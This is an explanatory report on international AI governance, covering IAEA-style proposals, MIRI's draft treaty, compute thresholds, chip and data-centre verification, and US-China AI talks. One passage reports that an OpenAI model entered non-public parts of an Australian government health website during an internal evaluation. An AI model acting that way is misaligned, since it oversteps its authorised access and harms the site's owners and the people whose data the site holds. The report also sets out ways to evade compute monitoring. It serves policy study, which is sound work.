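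Trade pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign markets. Few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China, so the threat of trade restrictions would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. Restrictions would also be hard to apply to software, since a customs officer can't tell, for example, whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model.

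The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out anything built under a government's direct authority for its military or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. The organization would therefore not cover a secret state project, the kind of cheating that Washington and Beijing have most reason to fear.

### Four institutions, with rivals last

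Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sets out a longer sequence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

1. Governments require companies to report large training runs, and later to get approval for them in advance.
2. An International AI Agency brings these national rules into line and checks that countries follow them. Like the IAEA, it also promotes the technology and shares its benefits.
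3. A Secure Chips Agreement, playing the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stops exports of the most advanced chips to countries without a certified regime.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training together.

The race between the US and China comes last in the sequence. "Agreements with adversaries" are the final phase of the fourth step, after the partners have merged the remaining projects into their own. China might deal with the agency sooner, since it has its own rules on generative AI and has taken part in international AI summits.

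The agency would start with modest work. National AI safety institutes, the government teams that test models, would share methods and results, and summits would turn these into common standards. The agency would then check simple things, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would try out remote monitoring and send auditors to data centres only later. Belfield thinks the whole scheme could take years or decades, and points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

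Countries would join mainly to get chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The countries where those chip supply companies are based therefore have a lot of leverage, but less over China than over anyone else. China makes its own chips, though much slower ones, and Beijing has already held up hundreds of thousands of American chips in Hong Kong.

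### A treaty to halt frontier training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

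The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work and could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need inspectors from both the United States and China to be on site and approve them in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. These limits are well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

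Governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a registered facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

The limits on research are the most unusual part. Scientists could no longer work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, better AI chips, or methods of training outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think a limit on compute would soon fail without these restrictions.

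A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, that the United States would give up its lead under it, and that governments could abuse the surveillance powers it creates. They think a private company in control of superintelligence would be a worse concentration of power.

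| | Trager and colleagues' organization | Belfield's agency and chips agreement | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | National laws and regulators | Companies and data centres | Chips, training runs and researchers |
| Who checks American and Chinese companies | Their own governments | Their own governments, later the agency | Inspectors from both countries |
| Rule for frontier training | Licence | Safety tests, perhaps prior approval | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
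| Main penalty | Loss of trade | Loss of advanced chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

### What the AI companies have proposed

Anthropic made an international proposal in a post on 4 June 2026, writing that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Quartz (2026) describes a coordinated mechanism for leading developers and governments. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear arms control and warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

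OpenAI has made both international and American proposals. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), called for an international organization that would coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow them down. The proposal is less definite than Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* makes it sound. It takes up a single paragraph and doesn't mention inspectors, votes or limits on compute.

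OpenAI's plans for the United States go further. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also wanted "compatible" international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Compatible standards would let each country keep its own regulator, which is closer to certification than to an IAEA.

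At Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for worldwide minimum standards. He would combine them with a shared laboratory, but he did not explain in his remarks who would enforce the standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their June proposals while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes the timing. A company about to go public benefits from looking responsible, and a vague proposal doesn't require it to give anything up. The proposals could still be sincere, but they and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that employees signed in July will mean little until somebody can check whether a rival has slowed down.

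### Counting the chips and finding them

A regulator would start by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and very few factories can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and follow it through packaging and sale until a registered data centre installed it. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction. The regulator would have to track Chinese-made chips in the same way, so foreign inspectors would need to work inside the factories that supply Huawei.

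Chips already in use are harder to count. Governments could order owners to declare them, then compare the declarations with several years of manufacturers' sales records. Smuggled chips would be missing from many of these records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's whole data centre in Horinger.

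The regulator would next have to find the data centres. A big one needs a substation, heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can see. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite pictures, without secret intelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They suggest that inspectors also visit aluminium smelters, because a government might disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity.

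### How long would a secret training run take?

Suppose again that each H100 averages 40 per cent of its top speed during training, which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- A cluster of 1,000 chips does 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It reaches 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- A cluster of 16 chips does 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It needs about 156 million seconds, or five years.

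Scher and colleagues assume faster training. They assume the chips use lower-precision numbers, which doubles their peak speed, and run at half that peak.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, as above | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | How easily others could find the site, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easily |
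| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | Perhaps with difficulty |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | With difficulty |

Annual visits to a registered site with 1,000 chips would be almost useless, because the operator could finish a dozen forbidden runs between visits. An operator with 100,000 chips could break the limit overnight. Inspectors or their equipment would have to be on site all the time, a much heavier burden than most nuclear plants face.

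Very small clusters would need little policing because they train models so slowly. Somebody with 16 chips would have to keep the project secret for years to produce a model that would have been behind the frontier even when they started.

An unregistered site with about 1,000 chips is the most troublesome case. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which any large government could afford. They would use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, not counting cooling, and could probably fit in an ordinary industrial building.

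A higher limit would make the regulator's job much easier. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. A thousand chips would take about eight years to reach it, so anyone who wanted to get there much sooner would have to build a facility large enough to spot by satellite. But a higher limit would also let everyone build more dangerous models openly.

### Watching what the chips do

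At a registered site, inspectors know where the chips are but not how they are being used. Most importantly, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is called inference. With current methods, chips that are training a large model must exchange data constantly, while inference needs much less communication. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would let the site serve customers but make it hard to train a large model there. They could also measure the site's electricity use, heat and network traffic.

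Inspectors could check an approved training run by repeating part of it. The operator would hand over the code and data, and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on computers they trusted, and compare the results. They would also add up the time the declared work should have taken, to see whether any chips had been used for something else.

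Belfield mentions a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

A regulator may soon need to monitor inference too. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Lehane reported that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. If models can do much of the work of designing their successors, a regulator has to know what people are using them for, and slow cables won't reveal that. Companies already look for users who ask for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough such monitoring is.

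### Inspections, informants and intelligence

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Under MIRI's draft, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would both be on the Council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw in a treaty whose main purpose is to reassure those two countries about each other. The IAEA's Board, by comparison, can find a country in breach by majority vote.

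Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence services to make up for this. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it collected. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would at least know where to investigate more closely.

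Researchers are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them and notice if several suddenly changed jobs or disappeared from view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing.

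A secret data centre also needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from reporting a violation, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. These protections would be less useful to an engineer at a guarded military site than to someone who had already reached a foreign embassy.

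### Ways around the limits

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and the 16 chips that needed five years to train it could do so in about 67 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

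A regulator could keep lowering its limits but would eventually have to inspect home computers. This is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research. Those restrictions would also be the hardest part of the treaty to check, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new method.

Distillation needs so little compute that chip monitoring would probably miss it. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 used only 10,750 examples. If each example contained 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model had 32 billion weights, one pass through the examples would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, at roughly six operations per weight for each token. That is a thousandth of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring begins, and sixteen chips could do it in less than half an hour.

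But a developer can distil only capabilities that a stronger model already has. If every country had stopped frontier training, there would be no new models to copy. Distillation is a bigger problem for the licensing schemes of Trager and Belfield, because licensed companies would keep releasing better models, which unlicensed companies could copy cheaply.

A cheat could also divide the work among many sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have just over 1,000 chips in total. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Slow links between distant sites currently make large training runs inefficient, so the draft also restricts research into overcoming this. The chips could come from old stocks, since one per cent of the lowest estimate for smuggled H100s would be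 enough.

### How much could the inspectors see?

An inspector who can tell whether a training run breaks the rules can usually learn something valuable from it. MIRI's draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for medium-sized runs, so Chinese officials would read American companies' code and vice versa. They could not take away any storage devices, but they could remember useful ideas from what they read.

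Trager and colleagues avoid much of this by having each country regulate its own companies. An American regulator would see OpenAI's secrets, a Chinese regulator would see DeepSeek's, and the international body would examine only how well each regulator worked. The weakness is that each government would have to trust the other country's regulator to report accurately on the companies it oversees.

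The international body would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards. A government might recommend a rule without explaining the discovery behind it, much as countries give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Trager and colleagues expect the leading countries would sometimes refuse to share information even on those terms.

Military data centres are even harder to monitor. MIRI's draft would let foreign inspectors rely more on instruments and less on visits at sensitive sites. Governments would insist on something like this, but these sites are also where they would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

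### Which methods are ready?

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Sales records and factory monitoring | Possible now, but weak on smuggled chips |
| Satellite pictures and electricity data | Work now for large sites |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | In use in the nuclear industry |
| Slow connections between chips | Possible with present training methods |
| Repeating declared work | Needs trials at full scale |
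| Tracking chips through software updates | Possible, but a government could defeat it |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | Need years of development |
| Checking what people use models for | Companies do some of it, with uncertain reliability |

The methods that need people on site are mostly ready, but most of their possible replacements still need development. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a capable government would struggle to defeat undetected. Making new chips with these controls, or refitting old ones, might then take another year or two. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar conclusion in 2026, although Martin and Kelly are more optimistic.

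An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on human inspectors living beside the world's largest data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were being used for, MIRI's draft would require the operator to switch them off.

### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Some critics think the comparison with the IAEA fails because governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. The reply is reasonable, but two governments can agree that a model is dangerous and each still want to have it first.

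Another criticism is that inspectors can't weigh software as they can uranium. Belfield answers that training is very physical. By 2030 the largest run might use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. His answer works for training frontier models but not for copies of a finished model, which fit on ordinary storage devices.

Critics also call the IAEA a failure, but Belfield says most assessments find the opposite. The agency's record supports him more on inspection than on enforcement. It detected North Korea's false declaration, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

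Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where politics can block a response. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement could do little about a violation by either.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the idea of an enforceable pause. It argues that even if inspectors detected every violation, complying governments could not force a sufficiently powerful government to stop. It adds that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

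The warning about surveillance is fair for a treaty that registers groups of 17 chips and tracks what scientists study, but exaggerated for one that sets a high limit on training. Belfield thinks such a limit would affect only five to ten very large companies.

No agency could force the United States or China to shut down a data centre, but the two countries could punish each other themselves. If one cheated, the other could start training again, as either superpower could have resumed building missiles during the Cold War. That threat deters cheating only if inspectors raise the alarm before the cheating country has gained much. At a site with 100,000 chips, they might have a few hours to notice that a forbidden training run had begun.

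## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. These are political promises rather than treaties, so either country could drop them without breaking international law. None of them limits what American or Chinese companies may build, and none provides for inspections.

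| Meeting | What was new | Where it is recorded | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI | Separate summaries | There was no promise to check |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | White House statement | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry | Yes, by turning up |
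| Washington, September 2026 | A date for the next talks, and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in different words | Only partly, because a government could keep an incident quiet |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | An American minister's television interview | No |

### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a polite meeting that produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American chip restrictions.

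Six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima at the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). The White House said they had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders had never said this together before.

The promise covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might detect an incoming missile or advise a president that an attack had begun. A president who launched on bad advice from that software would still have kept the promise. Neither country lets the other examine its nuclear command systems, so each has to trust the other to keep the promise.

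After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US government showed little interest in more safety talks, and the two countries mostly argued about chips.

### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI.

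Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" on AI, but that it was "a little hard" to impose them "when we are competing with each other". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal gangs.

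That is a sensible place to start, because neither government gains if criminals get hold of such a model. It also requires little of either government, since each would be guarding against outsiders rather than limiting itself.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The new dialogue began as part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss tariffs. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in one sentence that they also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry called this discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

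Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese text of the results, lists AI seventh. That item sets up a communication channel for "AI incidents" and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "in November 2026".

The American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, but it calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the incidents "SI incidents". It also sets the next exchange to take place "by" November, which would have allowed an earlier meeting.

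"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text records no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

The two terms may not mean the same thing, which could cause trouble if officials ever had to decide which incidents to report. An American official might take an "SI incident" to involve only the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might count any AI system.

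Trump remained reluctant to go further, saying at the time of the September summit that he did not want new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi held that the dialogue could continue and that the two countries should work together to prevent misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's report on American reactions to the visit.

### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have published very little about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what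 should happen after an alert.

A recent accident shows why such a channel could be useful. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Its engineers would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could have reassured them, but Washington could have sent one only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it. Even then, Beijing might not have believed the warning, because a government that had ordered a real attack would also have reason to call it an accident.

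Evidence would make a warning more convincing. The United States could, for example, share records of what the model had done, though these might reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. He warns that even this could be hard because the two governments distrust each other.

The channel falls short of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which journalists have compared it. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cable. In 1971 the two superpowers also listed events that each had to report at once, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or unidentified objects on a missile warning system. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lack shared criteria of this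 kind for AI, and that one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

A channel also works only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the two governments would probably need both to handle an AI incident that looked like an attack.

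### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue in a speech on 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. This agenda was American, since China had not listed either subject in its public summary of the September agreement.

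Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

The next day Bessent described a much more specific agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

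If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended their 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to other kinds of force. But the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and Xi may well have said more in private. The remark could equally be a general statement of principle that Bessent, who had an interest in reporting a success, presented as a commitment.

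Even Bessent's words leave the scope of the promise unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing a single target, whereas "major military actions" might cover only the start of a large operation. "Involved" is also unclear, since it would include an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute and so has little control over the choice.

Inspectors would struggle to check either version of the promise. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. The promise might still do some good, because it gives officers in both militaries an argument against handing decisions to machines too quickly.

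### The November talks and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, the caption above Abiri's article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as set for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session.

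Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. If the round of talks is only late, neither side has broken a binding rule, and a short delay would matter less than what the officials discuss when they meet. Gilad Abiri thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address unresolved tariff issues, including a trade truce they extended by only two months in September. An AI announcement is possible, but it would compete for attention with the truce deadline, which affects far more voters.

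### Who would carry out an agreement?

Responsibility for the talks has moved since 2024. In Geneva that year, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. A Chinese foreign ministry department that deals with North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. In 2026 the leads were Bessent and He Lifeng, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

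Both men are senior enough to strike a bargain, but neither runs the agencies that would have to carry it out.

| Subject of an agreement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Internet regulator, with the science and industry ministries |
| Chips and data centres | Bureau of Industry and Security | Planning commission, industry ministry and commerce ministry |
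| Military use | Department of Defense | People's Liberation Army |

A common rule on testing would be easier for China to enforce than for the United States. China's internet regulator already requires companies to assess and register public chatbots before launch, although it focuses heavily on political content. Bessent said in May that American companies' cooperation with the government had been entirely voluntary. Washington could promise to share its testing methods with Beijing, but it would probably need a new law to promise that every American company would use them.

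Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages, because the two delegations meet often and each has things the other wants. The risk is that either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on other issues. China objected to American chip restrictions in Geneva, and a China Daily editorial of 12 November 2026 accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while limiting exports of advanced technology to China. The editorial called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits. Days later, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again.

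If Beijing made safety cooperation depend on access to better chips, Washington would probably refuse, since it sees the chips as the source of its lead. A failed tariff negotiation could also end the AI talks. An incident channel, at least, ought to keep working even when relations have otherwise broken down, which is a good reason to move it out of the trade talks once it exists.

### Competing plans for everyone else

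China presents its talks with the United States as an additional path for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach, Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, as Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports.

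The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who review the evidence each year but may not tell governments what to do. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets governments compare policies but cannot make rules. The United States was nevertheless one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

China has also proposed an organization of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang put it forward in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. Its main aims are to coordinate national rules and help poorer countries develop and use AI. Countries that already rely on cheap Chinese models would have an obvious reason to join. WAICO is not meant to carry out inspections, and the Trump administration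 seems very unlikely to join a body that China designed and would host.

Britain has a third plan, the "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November 2026 and which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact's subjects include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and a common rule on disclosing incidents could supply the definitions that their own channel lacks. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it.

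Trump has left little room for any of these plans. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump was slightly softer in Shenzhen, where he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

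Xi sounds much more favourable to international rules, but supporting the UN commits him to very little. China could outvote the United States in the General Assembly with the help of developing countries, and its Security Council veto would protect it from penalties. China has not said it would let foreign inspectors into Huawei's data centres, as a regulator like the IAEA would require.

### The distance to a shared laboratory or a regulator

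The September agreement, like the 1985 summit statement that gave ITER its political backing, does not commit anyone to build anything. But Reagan and Gorbachev could adopt a project their scientists had already begun. American and Chinese scientists have no common design for an AI laboratory, and the governments' announcements mention no shared site, budget or staff.

A regulator is even further off. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI, but have not yet published a list of what they would use it for. The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to get from their hotline to regular inspections on each other's soil.

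## Would restraint hand the lead to the rival?

A pause of a few weeks would not give China the lead in AI, because American models are about seven months ahead. A pause of several years probably would, if China continued at full speed. If both countries slowed down, the result would depend on what they had agreed to limit.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bluntly stated the race-dynamics objection on 8 September 2026, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said the same week that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

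The argument behind these remarks is serious. The country with the best AI may soon have the best cyberweapons and the fastest science, and its AI may help it build the next generation sooner. A lead of a few months could then grow. If the United States held back and China did not, Washington might discover its mistake too late to catch up. Its caution would not have made the world much safer either, because China would have built the dangerous system anyway.

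The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same point about a ban on superintelligence. It warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

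### Would China agree?

Chinese officials and advisers have rejected the American companies' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). In September, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

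The Chinese version of the objection is that limits would freeze an American lead. For example, in an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the AI industry should slow itself down, but also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei expected China to cooperate on pacing AI development while he openly tried to widen the American lead.

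Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, met the same suspicion in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls mentioning that the two superpowers needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

China's refusal of a slowdown that comes with a chip ban is weak evidence about whether it would accept one that bound both countries equally. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for AI talks. The two countries would have to separate a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show that its rules also bound its own companies.

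The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the United States has mostly met the second condition. The federal government used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. Beijing may be harder to convince, because the federal government has kept its testing framework secret and Illinois is only one state.

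Bessent was predicting how China would respond to an offer that Washington does not seem to have made. Neither government's published account of the autumn talks mentions a mutual slowdown, and the Trump administration had already rejected the idea when American companies proposed it.

### Would China sign and then cheat?

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. China has reason to doubt the United States too, since Washington left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying.

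Anyone who cheated would need a big operation to take the lead. Inspectors might miss a site with 1,000 H100 chips, but at the training speed assumed earlier, those chips would take almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan. Getting there within a year would take about 80,000 chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, which satellites can see.

This makes secret sites less of a concern, but a secret improvement in training methods could still reduce the number of chips required. A government that stole another country's model weights would not need to train the model at all.

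### What would a kept agreement cost?

If both countries obeyed an agreement that capped the size of training runs near today's frontier, Chinese companies would soon reach the cap and the American lead in models would shrink or disappear. If the agreement instead froze the number of AI chips, the United States would keep about five times as much compute as China for as long as the agreement lasted.

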